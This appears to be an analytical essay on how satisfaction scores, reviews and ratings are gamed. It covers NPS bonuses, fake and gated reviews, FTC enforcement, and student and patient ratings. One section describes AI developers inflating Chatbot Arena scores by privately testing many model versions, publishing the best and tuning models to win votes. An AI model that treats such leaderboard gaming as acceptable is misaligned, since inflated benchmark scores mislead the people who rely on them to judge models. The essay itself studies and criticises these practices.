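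The wording of the request matters as well. *Mere Measurement Plus* reports a field experiment in which some retail customers received a survey that first asked what had gone well. Over the following year, they spent 8.25% more than customers whose survey left out this question. The American Marketing Association's *Want to Increase Sales?* (2017) gives the averages as $143.16 and $132.25. These customers described a good experience in their own words, and nobody pressed them for a score. But Colvin also lists an opening question that invites praise among the tricks for raising scores, so a company that uses one to encourage sales may make its satisfaction scores less reliable.

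An employee who pleads for high scores collects the bonus this month, but if the pleading drives customers away, the employer loses future sales. Employees who expect to change jobs soon have little reason to care about those sales.

### When a satisfaction bonus is worth paying

The same short-sightedness can also be a reason to reward satisfaction. In *Customer Satisfaction Incentives*, Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt (1994) distinguish ephemeral effort from enduring effort, whose benefits last. Pressing a customer to buy a car today might be ephemeral effort, while finding one that will still suit the customer in three years would be enduring effort. Employees who care less about the future than the firm does will neglect enduring effort. The firm cannot easily observe how they divide their time, but it can get some indication from customers' satisfaction.

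In the model, the firm chooses a pay scheme to maximise profit, and employees choose the effort that suits them best under it. Customers decide how much to buy based on the firm's initial reputation, the employees' efforts and the price. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the weight the pay scheme gives to customer satisfaction should depend on how short-sighted employees are and how precisely the firm can measure it.

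A much simpler model shows how these two factors interact. Suppose that enduring effort b earns the firm g × b in later profit and costs the employee b²/2. Their combined payoff is highest when b = g. But an employee who expects to leave soon acts as if only a fraction δ of the later profit mattered, and so chooses b = δg.

Now the firm pays a bonus of w for each point of measured satisfaction, which equals b plus random error. Effort rises to δg + w. But the random error also makes pay less predictable, and the firm has to compensate employees for this risk. If the error has variance σ² and r measures how much employees dislike risk, the compensation costs rσ²w²/2. The best bonus is then

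w = (1 − δ)g / (1 + rσ²).

If g is 1, δ is 0.4 and there is no measurement error, the best bonus is 0.6, which raises effort from 0.4 to the ideal level of 1. If rσ² is 1, the best bonus falls to 0.3 and effort reaches only 0.7.

Gaming can be added to this simple model as a second kind of effort, m, which raises the measured score by m, does nothing for customers and costs the employee km²/2. The employee chooses m = w/k, and the best bonus becomes

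w = (1 − δ)g / (1 + rσ² + 1/k).

If k is 0.5, so that gaming takes employees half as much effort as the same amount of real service, the best bonus falls to 0.15. Service improves by 0.15, but the score rises by 0.45 because employees add 0.3 through gaming. A smaller bonus would reduce both the service improvement and the gaming, but gaming would still account for two-thirds of the increase in the score. A company that judged the scheme by its scores would therefore think it three times as effective as it was, whatever the size of the bonus.

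Measurement error is a serious problem for individual employees. If p is the share of promoters and d the share of detractors, the standard error of an NPS from n responses is

100 × √((p + d − (p − d)²) / n).

If 55% of customers are promoters and 20% are detractors, the standard error of a Net Promoter Score (NPS) based on n responses is about 79/√n points. For a salesperson with seven surveys, that is 30 points, so luck can easily decide who gets the bonus. Best Buy listed a three-point rise in NPS among its departing chief executive's achievements. With the same split of customers, a rise that size would be twice its standard error only with about 5,500 responses in each year, which a national retailer can collect but a single employee can't.

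Hauser and colleagues recommend surveying former and potential customers as well as current ones. Otherwise a firm can look better simply because its unhappy customers have left. They also recommend measuring satisfaction with competitors and breaking the results down by group of employees. The breakdown matters because one group can be blamed for another's service. A former Best Buy employee told the Journal that his store received a bad score because of a customer's poor experience at a different Best Buy. Some boards seem to consider competitors, since O'Connell and O'Sullivan (2011) found that satisfaction relative to a company's peers influenced chief executives' bonuses.

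### Whether the NPS predicts growth

Companies might reasonably put up with some gaming if the NPS were "the one number you need to grow", as Reichheld's 2003 article called it. But Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), in *The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth*, point out that Reichheld disclosed little about how he reached this conclusion. His analysis seems to have covered about 50 companies, and he showed results for only 14. He also measured growth from two years before the survey to one year after it, so much of the growth the score supposedly predicted had already happened.

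Keiningham and co-authors (2007) tested the claim on 21 Norwegian firms in five industries. NPS had an average correlation of 0.15 with revenue growth, which Dawes describes as weak, and did no better than ordinary satisfaction measures. Lundmark and colleagues note that the survey used a 10-point scale instead of Reichheld's 11-point one, which gave his supporters some grounds to object.

Other studies support Reichheld. Dawes cites work by Sauro, who found an average correlation of about 0.6 between the NPS and revenue growth over the following two years, across several industries. Another study found that sales grew faster at a British furniture retailer's higher-scoring branches. But growing companies often keep growing. If past growth also raises the NPS, for example because people like to recommend a successful brand, the score will predict future growth without causing it. A study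 of a business-to-business market in New Zealand found that the NPS was correlated with past, present and future revenue, which fits this explanation.

Baehre and co-authors (2022) found that the NPS of American sportswear brands predicted sales in the next quarter when the survey included people who didn't buy the brand. Dawes objects that people rarely recommend a brand they hardly know, so the score may have been measuring brand awareness. Still, a survey that includes non-buyers has an advantage over companies' own surveys, because salespeople can't plead with non-buyers for high scores.

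Lundmark and colleagues tried to test the NPS fairly, using Reichheld's exact question. They had 53 observations of 30 companies from five surveys of American adults between 2006 and 2015, and they controlled for industry and year. The NPS did not reliably predict growth over any of the six periods they tried, and its estimated relationship with growth from the survey year to the next was slightly negative. Changing the cut-offs, rewording the question, adding non-customers and allowing for a non-linear relationship didn't help.

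These results don't rule out a relationship between NPS and growth. When the researchers measured growth as Reichheld had, their estimate implied that a company with an NPS 20 points higher would grow about 1.5 percentage points faster a year. That would be valuable if real, but with a p-value of 0.18, the data are also compatible with no relationship, or with one more than twice as strong. Lundmark and colleagues argue that 53 observations should be enough because Reichheld seems to have used about the same number, but his sample may have been too small too. General satisfaction with the company didn't predict growth in their data either. Even the most promising question, which asked how many times people had actually recommended the company, gave mixed results.

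The NPS is also a weak predictor of what individual customers will do. Dawes describes a test by Airbnb, which began asking guests the NPS question in 2013. Guests who gave higher scores were more likely to book again and to refer others. But once Airbnb accounted for other information, the score did not significantly improve its predictions of who would book again, and promoters referred people at a rate only 4% higher than detractors.

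Bain replies that companies' own analyses are better than those of outside researchers. It reports that at Charles Schwab, a brokerage, the 10% of branches with the highest NPS grew 30% faster on average than the whole branch network. Several companies told the Journal that their scores were correlated with revenue, but none would release the data. The published evidence is compatible with a modest link between the NPS and growth, but gives little reason to think that the NPS predicts growth better than other satisfaction measures do. Gaming cannot explain the weak results of Lundmark and colleagues, because they collected the scores independently of the companies' staff. Scores that employees have manipulated would probably predict growth even less well.

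### Reichheld on bonuses

Reichheld agrees that gaming has damaged the credibility of the NPS, and he blames companies for misusing it. He co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article that criticized frontline bonuses and proposed earned growth, an accounting measure, to complement the score. He told the Journal that using the NPS for bonuses and as a performance indicator was "completely bogus", and that he had not foreseen how people would distort the score for their own benefit. In Bain & Company's *The Dubious Argument Against NPS*, he argued that frontline pay should "almost never" depend on customer feedback scores.

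Markey is less strict. After describing the luxury-car salesman and other cases of gaming, he concluded that most companies should eventually tie pay to feedback scores, once they have a reliable measure and meet certain other conditions. A Bain & Company article about a skilled repairman who told a customer that "10s are good" blames such begging for high scores on the managers who design the incentives.

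Bonuses are a plausible cause of gaming, but the evidence is mostly anecdotes from people inside these companies. A stronger test would compare similar branches with and without a bonus, using a survey that employees could not influence. Even without frontline bonuses, executives would still want good scores to show investors. Dawes adds that begging can occur with any customer survey that managers use to judge staff, not just the NPS.

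Many companies that use the NPS say they learn more from customers' comments than from the number. Steve Bennett adopted the score early as chief executive of Intuit, a software company, but reportedly asked employees to stop using it when he later ran Symantec. He told the Journal that the open-ended question after the rating was more meaningful. Written comments on dealership surveys don't count toward the salesperson's score, so Matt Jones advises buyers with a minor complaint to give a 10 and put it in the comments.

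## Fake, bought and suppressed reviews, and selective testing on chatbot leaderboards

A car salesperson who pleads for a high score still needs the buyer to give it, whereas a firm on a public review site can write reviews itself, pay others to write them or keep bad ones from appearing. Nobody can reliably identify fake reviews by reading them, so researchers look for patterns that are hard to explain without cheating.

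### Hotels with a motive to cheat

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of 2,931 American hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from its own customers, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor, so faking a review was much cheaper on TripAdvisor. The sites may attract different travellers, so a difference between their reviews would be weak evidence of faking on its own. The researchers therefore tested whether the difference was larger for hotels with a stronger motive to cheat. They argued that fake reviews most benefit an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels, and least benefit a branded chain hotel whose owner has many others.

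Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels with a strong motive to fake reviews had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, relative to other hotels. The neighbours of these hotels had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, which suggests sabotage. The estimates amount to about seven extra positive reviews for an independent hotel with a small owner and about six extra negative ones for the hotel next door, when the average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor.

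The result for neighbours is the more convincing of the two. Independent hotels might simply appeal to the kind of guest who uses TripAdvisor, but the ownership of the hotel next door should make little difference to a guest.

Fake negative reviews of a competitor also move a high average further than fake positive reviews of one's own business. Suppose a hotel has 114 genuine reviews averaging 3.8 stars. Six fake five-star reviews raise the average to 3.86, while six fake one-star reviews lower it to 3.66. The imbalance grows as the average approaches five stars.

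### Who cheats on Yelp

Yelp uses software to identify suspicious reviews and exclude them from a restaurant's average rating. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used these filtered reviews as a proxy for fraud. Roughly 16% of restaurant reviews were filtered, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. The share of fake reviews may be different, because the software can reject honest reviews and miss skilful fakes.

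Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which depend less on Yelp, had fewer suspicious positive reviews. Restaurants received suspicious negative reviews more often when competition increased. Luca and Zervas checked these patterns against businesses that a Yelp sting had caught trying to buy reviews, and the results supported their findings.

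It makes sense for restaurants with few reviews to cheat more. A fake five-star review raises a 3.0 average to 3.5 if the restaurant has three other reviews, but only to 3.02 if it has 99.

### Bought reviews from real buyers

Requiring proof of purchase makes fake reviews more expensive, but it doesn't stop a seller who is willing to pay for the purchase. On Amazon, sellers used private Facebook groups to recruit shoppers, then refunded them after they bought the product and posted a five-star review.

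*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 products that sellers had promoted in such groups. A team of students joined the groups and recorded when each seller started and stopped recruiting, while the researchers tracked the products' ratings, prices, advertising and sales ranks. In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers extrapolate from the groups they watched and estimate that as many as 4.5 million sellers used such groups in a year, which seems very high.

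Average ratings and the number of reviews rose while sellers were recruiting reviewers, but the increase was short-lived. Sellers of products with many reviews and high ratings did this too. Because a seller who buys reviews may also advertise more or cut prices, it is hard to tell what caused any extra sales. A sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy helped the researchers separate these causes, and they concluded that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

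They also wanted to know whether the practice harmed shoppers. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. The researchers inferred that the products involved were mostly low-quality. If sellers of good new products had been buying reviews merely to get noticed, as they might buy advertising, later customers would have been satisfied. Some of the one-star reviews may have come from buyers who found an ordinary product disappointing after reading inflated praise, but those buyers had been misled too.

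### Review gating

A firm can also improve its public score without false reviews, through review gating. It privately asks customers how satisfied they are, then sends happy customers a link to a public review site and unhappy ones a private complaint form.

Suppose that of 100 customers, 60 would give five stars, 20 would give four and 20 would give one, and that half of each group will write a review if sent to the public page. The average is 4.0 if the firm sends everyone there, but 4.75, with no one-star reviews, if it sends only the first two groups. Insurers that survey only customers whose claims were paid inflate their private scores in the same way. Filters like Yelp's do little against gating because every review that appears is genuine.

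### The American rule and its enforcement

In August 2024 the FTC, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, announced a rule on reviews and testimonials. It forbids:

- fake reviews, including reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product
- payment for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by a company's managers or employees that hide the connection
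- supposedly independent review sites that the company controls
- suppression of bad reviews, whether by threats or by presenting a filtered selection as complete
- trade in fake followers and similar signs of popularity

The ban on suppression covers reviews that customers have written or are trying to publish. It doesn't clearly cover gating, because a gated customer may never try to publish a review, but the FTC can still use its older powers against deceptive practices. A legal commentary on Mondaq cites cases the FTC brought under those powers before the rule existed, against Sunday Riley, a cosmetics company whose staff allegedly posted fake reviews, and Fashion Nova, a clothing retailer that allegedly blocked reviews below four stars. The rule's main change is to let the FTC seek civil penalties for knowing violations, up to $53,088 each according to the law firm KJK (2026).

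Enforcement began slowly. On 22 December 2025 the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). KJK says the FTC objected to practices such as paying employees to collect five-star reviews from friends and family. The letters were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that on 11 May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois filed a complaint against Premium Home Service and its owner. They accuse the company of creating and buying fake reviews, some from employees and relatives, and are seeking civil penalties.

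In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability, but the order bars it from suppressing negative reviews. The allegations also concerned delivery times, customer service and the origin of its cotton, so the sum is weak evidence of what suppressing reviews costs a company.

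Businesses that post fake reviews written by AI can still face penalties under the rule, but the FTC has retreated from pursuing the companies that make the tools. On the day it announced the warning letters, it cancelled an earlier settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate reviews. The hotel, Yelp and Amazon studies all use data from before such tools were widely available. Writing a plausible fake now costs almost nothing, so the studies' estimates may not reflect how common fakes are today, although a seller who needs proof of purchase still has to pay for the product.

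### Ranking chatbots by votes

AI developers also compete for a public score. Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, lets a user type a request and shows answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. This design removes some causes of high star ratings. Voters don't know whose feelings or income they might hurt, and they can't give both answers top marks because they have to compare them.

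Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each chatbot a score R and assumes that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it 64% of the time, and a model that leads by 200 points should win 76% of the time. The ranking software finds the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76% of the time.

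The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that private testing breaks this assumption. They examined data from January 2024 to April 2025, covering two million battles and 243 models. Some of the researchers work for the AI company Cohere, and the team began the study after Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

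"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10, Reka, a smaller company, tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

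Each extra version also brings in more users' requests, which developers can use for training. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators object that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

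### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model, and luck makes each score either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. At least one score is too high in three cases out of four, so the better score is too high by an average of (10 + 10 + 10 − 10) / 4 = 5 points. With ten copies, the best score is almost certain to be 10 points too high.

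Real errors are closer to a bell curve. For a model that wins about half of its n battles, the standard error of its score is roughly 347/√n points, if there are no ties and the opponents' scores are known. That gives 11 points after 1,000 battles and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true score, on average, if all the versions were equally good.

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
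|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The paper's simulations are less convincing. It reports in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These cannot both be true of the same simulation, because testing more versions cannot lower the expected maximum. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly six times what chance alone would produce after 1,000 votes.

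### The operators' reply and the present rules

Arena's operators replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. By the operators' own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. They also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the main criticism, since a developer who publishes the best score benefits from this kind of error.

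The operators' stronger argument is that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. If the best of 27 versions has 1,000 votes and a score 22 points too high, 3,000 new votes reduce the average error to 5.5 points, because the lucky votes are then a quarter of the total. The operators also denied favouring large companies, saying that every developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that they had helped Cohere test nine in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

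Arena at first promised to mark a model's score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and only until 2,000 fresh votes came in. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, are stricter. Any model that users tested anonymously before release now has a preliminary score until it has enough fresh votes, though the rules don't specify how many. A developer that lists a model before launch must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

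Arena still lets developers test multiple versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues asked it to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on the versions tested, such as three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

### What fresh votes leave in place

Fresh votes remove the luck from a version's score but keep its real advantage with voters. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds a standard error of 11. The top-scoring version will seem about 46 points above average, and about 35 of those points are real, in the sense that voters would continue to prefer it. The operators welcome this effect. According to The Decoder, they argued that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

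Llama 4 shows why others disagree. The version Meta entered in the leaderboard reached second place, but the different version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the first version "to optimize for human preference". The rule that the tested and released models must match addresses this substitution, but a developer can still release a model it has tuned to win votes.

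Some influences on votes are unrelated to the answers. In 2026 Arena began inserting battles into ordinary conversations with a single chatbot. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena records where each answer appeared and which company's model came before, so it was able to add a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry calculation.

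## What happens to quality that customers cannot judge

A voter on Arena can see which of two answers is clearer or friendlier but often can't tell which one is correct. Customers of mechanics, doctors and teachers have the same problem. A driver notices whether the garage was polite and quick but may never learn whether the mechanic replaced a part that still worked. Economists call the first kind of quality experience quality, because customers can judge it once they have used the service, and the second credence quality, because customers have to take it on trust even afterward.

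Rewarding employees for high ratings gives them a reason to work harder on whatever customers notice. The work customers don't notice may get worse, stay the same or improve, depending on how the two kinds of work affect each other.

### Two tasks and one score

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general argument in a 1991 article on jobs that divide an employee's effort between several tasks. If the tasks compete for time and attention, a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. An employer who can measure only one task may therefore do better to pay a flat wage. One of their examples was that teachers might neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, out of conscience or interest, since otherwise a flat wage would achieve nothing.

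Suppose a mechanic provides v points of visible service and h points of hidden repair quality. Conscience makes each point worth 6 to him, and the garage pays a bonus of w for each visible point. His effort costs him (v² + h²)/2 + svh, where s measures how much the two tasks get in each other's way. He chooses v and h to maximise

(6 + w)v + 6h − (v² + h²)/2 − svh,

which gives

v = (6 + w − 6s) / (1 − s²) and h = (6 − 6s − sw) / (1 − s²).

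The table shows what happens when the garage introduces a bonus of 3.

| How the tasks interact | Visible service | Hidden repair quality |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (s = 0.5) | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
| They are independent (s = 0) | 6 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| They help each other (s = −0.5) | 12 → 16 | 12 → 14 |

When the tasks compete, each extra point of visible service lowers repair quality by half a point. If customers benefit equally from both, doubling visible service still leaves them better off, because the total rises from 8 to 10. But if a point of repair quality is worth three times as much to them, the total value falls from 16 to 14. In the earlier model of bonuses and gaming, employees who gamed the score wasted the company's money but served customers no worse. Here the bonus harms customers even though the mechanic hasn't cheated.

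### Why three stars can be enough

*Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) models the surveys that customers receive straight after a service. A retailer decides whether to survey customers and how to pay its employee. The employee divides effort between giving customers a pleasant experience and doing thorough work, which customers cannot judge (credence quality). Customers then decide whether to come back. The retailer learns from the ratings only about the effort that went into the experience, and the employee provides credence quality purely out of altruism. Ratings also make customers more aware of the good experience they received.

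In this model, surveys raise satisfaction, but the retailer has to pay for them and for the additional effort. Surveys are profitable when they cost little, most customers appreciate the extra attention, expectations are low and satisfied customers bring in a lot of future business. Even free surveys don't always increase profit.

Fay and Kozehgaran advise businesses that "a reliable 3 out of 5 stars" can be more profitable than top marks. In a simplified example, a customer returns to a garage if experience and repair quality add up to at least 10 points, and the mechanic provides 7 points of repair quality out of conscience. Three points of experience are then enough to bring the customer back, and a fourth and fifth would cost the garage more in pay with no benefit to it.

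If the customer's expectations rise to 13 points, even five points of experience are too few. The garage then does best to give up on satisfying this customer and stop paying for friendliness, so higher expectations can lead to worse service. The example also suggests why surveys can become more valuable where technical quality matters most. Good repairs bring customers close to being satisfied, so a little friendliness is enough to satisfy them.

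Fewer customers can end up satisfied when employees are more altruistic. For example, good repairs alone might satisfy most customers, so the garage might drop its survey and lose those who also wanted attention.

The advice about three stars suits a private survey better than a public platform. An Uber driver with an average of 3 would have lost access to the app, and an Airbnb host with that average would have been rated far below competing hosts. Even in a private survey, an average of 3 may be a bad sign if most customers give five stars for adequate service. The advice also concerns the retailer's profit, which can rise while customers get less than they want.

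Fay and Kozehgaran warn against making funding, licences or bonuses depend heavily on immediate ratings in health care, education and finance. A doctor might put bedside manner ahead of difficult clinical decisions, and a financial adviser might reassure clients who need to hear bad news. They recommend adding slower measures such as recovery rates, learning gains and investment returns. These warnings go further than the model, which describes a profit-seeking retailer and contains no data on doctors or advisers. But researchers have compared ratings with later results in teaching and medicine.

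### Popular professors and later grades

Students can judge whether a lecturer is clear, but they can't easily judge how well a course has prepared them for courses they haven't taken yet. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, measured this preparation at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so the best students can't choose the best professors. Everyone must then take later courses that build on introductory calculus, even if their calculus professor was bad. Calculus professors all use the same syllabus and exams, and each grades one exam question for every student, so a lenient professor can't do much to raise their own students' scores.

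A professor who was one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores in introductory calculus by about 5% of a standard deviation. Professors affected scores in later courses by a similar amount, but the professors who did well at raising introductory scores were not the ones who did well at raising later scores.

Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in introductory calculus and lower ratings to those whose classes did well in later courses. This was true of all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, including one about how much the students had learned. In their rankings of the professors, ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with results in the introductory course and −0.31 with results in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for ratings.

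Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in the introductory course and better in later ones. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors stick closely to the exam, which all professors see in advance, while experienced ones teach the subject more broadly. But they also consider that students may work harder in later courses to make up for a disappointing first grade, in which case the unpopular professors would deserve less credit.

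The rankings also overstate how certain the trade-off is. They show a correlation of −0.68 between a professor's effects on introductory and later results, but the main statistical model implies only about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which had randomly assigned the students who entered in 1998 to classes. Teachers who were one standard deviation better at improving students' later grades were rated about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality. That drop would take a teacher from the middle of the rankings to the 31st percentile.

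Braga and colleagues explain this with a model in which teachers mix real teaching with drilling for the exam. If μ is the share of real teaching and e is a student's effort, the student's grade is

μh(e) + (1 − μ)g,

where h(e) is the grade that effort earns under real teaching and g is the grade that everyone gets from drilling. Students rate the teacher according to how well off they feel, which depends on both the grade and the effort it took.

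Suppose h(e) is 2√e and g is 1, and that each unit of effort reduces the net benefit by 0.5 for an able student and by 2 for a struggling student. With a teacher who only does real teaching, the able student puts in 4 units of effort and gets a grade of 4, for a net benefit of 2. The struggling student puts in 0.25 units and gets a grade of 1, for a net benefit of 0.5. With a teacher who only drills, both get a grade of 1 without any effort, for a net benefit of 1. The able student therefore prefers the real teacher. The struggling student gets the same grade from either teacher and rates the one who drills higher because that grade took no effort.

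Two further results fit this model. Ratings matched teachers' effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-ability students, and students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, as they might if they were partly reporting their mood.

### Hard courses and generous grades

A later study at the United States Naval Academy suggests that students recognize good teaching but also penalize teachers for making them work. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) used students' final exam scores and their course grades, which instructors partly controlled. In science and mathematics, the finals were common exams that instructors did not mark for their own students. Instructors who raised exam scores also raised their students' grades in the next course, so there was no trade-off of the kind Carrell and West had found. But among instructors with similar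 effects on exam scores, the students of more generous graders did worse in the next course.

Insler and colleagues also used ratings from the website Rate My Professors, which covered 321 of the 686 instructors. Students of instructors with higher overall ratings did worse in later courses. However, students gave low overall ratings to instructors they considered difficult, and those instructors' students did better later. Once the researchers took difficulty into account, students of instructors with higher overall ratings did better later, though difficulty mattered about four times as much.

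Low ratings were informative too. Students of the lowest-rated quarter of instructors later did worse than students of instructors in the middle, and this gap was larger than the one between the highest-rated quarter and the middle. A university could therefore use ratings to look for bad teachers even if it couldn't use them to find the best. But these ratings came from volunteers, an average of only 13 per instructor, so they may not represent the whole class.

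In *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction*, Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto (2007) found that students' evaluations were unrelated to learning once current grades were taken into account. They attribute this partly to students not knowing how much they had learned.

More recent evidence from Texas is slightly more favourable to student ratings. *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025) compared students who had previously taken similar courses but now had different instructors. At Texas Tech University, students of higher-rated instructors did slightly better the following semester, but the ratings were uncorrelated with students' earnings after college. Ratings correlated nearly twice as strongly with the average grades instructors gave as with instructors' effect on students' later grades.

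The Texas Tech results may differ from the Air Force Academy's partly because success was measured differently. Next-semester grades at Texas Tech include courses that students chose themselves, some unrelated or easy, whereas the academy's students had to take courses that relied on calculus. The negative relationship at the academy is therefore not a general rule, but ratings were a poor guide to lasting benefits at Texas Tech too.

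All of these studies compare instructors with one another, so they don't show whether instructors teach differently when their jobs depend on ratings. The incentive to do so exists at least at Texas Tech, where Warnick and colleagues found that instructors without a permanent position were much less likely to keep their jobs if their ratings were in the bottom 5%.

### Satisfied patients

Patients can tell whether a doctor listened to them, but they often can't tell whether they needed a prescription. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 American adults. The patients had reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and had given their care an overall rating from 0 to 10. The researchers divided them into four groups by satisfaction and compared the groups' medical care the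 following year, adjusting for differences in health, income, insurance and previous use of care.

| Outcome | Most satisfied group compared with least satisfied |
|---|---|
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher |
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower, borderline significance |
| Risk of death over an average of 3.9 years | 26% higher |

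Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may receive more optional care, which carries its own risks. They cite a British study of antibiotics for chest infections and an American trial involving requests for advertised antidepressants. They summarize this research as showing that doctors often agree to requests for care with little or no medical benefit, and that patients are more satisfied when they do.

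The higher death rate is weak evidence that satisfaction leads to harmful care. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 5% to 53%, and only the most satisfied group had a clearly higher risk. The risk in the two middle groups was just 8% and 2% higher than in the least satisfied group. If each increase in satisfaction led to more harmful treatment, the risk should have risen more steadily. The extra spending was also only about $400 per patient a year, which seems too little to raise deaths by a quarter.

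Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, argued that the result might be spurious for several methodological reasons. One general concern is that seriously ill patients may rely on and appreciate their doctors more. Fenton and colleagues tested this by leaving out patients who had poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, and the difference in mortality grew to 44%. That makes the explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out illnesses that the survey missed.

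Health can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because people who feel well may be easier to satisfy. *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival* reports that lung cancer patients who were completely satisfied with their care lived longer than the others. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how healthy the patients felt.

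Other evidence links high ratings to better care. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* found higher mortality in counties where health facilities had lower online ratings. The researchers lean towards the explanation that these facilities provide worse care, though people in less healthy counties may also rate the same care more harshly. Fenton and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied patients are more likely to follow their doctors' advice, which should help them if the advice is good. But they also cite a study of vulnerable older patients in which satisfaction was not associated with the technical quality of care.

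Patient ratings, whatever they measure, affect how much American hospitals are paid. As of 2018, patient surveys accounted for 25% of Medicare's pay-for-performance programme, according to *Patient satisfaction, patients leaving hospital against medical advice and mortality*, an Italian study.

### Good guides can be bad targets

An employer who rewards ratings can make hidden quality worse, even when the ratings are an accurate guide to it. Suppose a garage has three mechanics like the one in the earlier example, whose tasks compete (s = 0.5). They differ only in conscientiousness, so each point of quality is worth 3 to one, 6 to another and 9 to the third. The garage again introduces a bonus of 3 for each point of visible service.

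| Value the mechanic places on a point of quality | Visible service | Hidden repair quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 0 |
| 6 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
| 9 | 6 → 10 | 6 → 4 |

All three mechanics do worse repairs after the bonus, but the one with the best visible service still does the best repairs, as he did before. Customers are right to choose him, and a researcher comparing the three would find a perfect correlation between visible and hidden quality.

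Rewarding ratings can also improve hidden quality even when the people with the highest ratings currently provide less of it. Suppose naturally entertaining professors are more popular than naturally rigorous ones but teach their students less. Rewarding ratings might still improve teaching if all the professors responded by preparing their lectures more carefully. The effect depends on whether visible and hidden quality rise together once people are rewarded for the score, which a comparison of ratings with outcomes at one point in time can't show.

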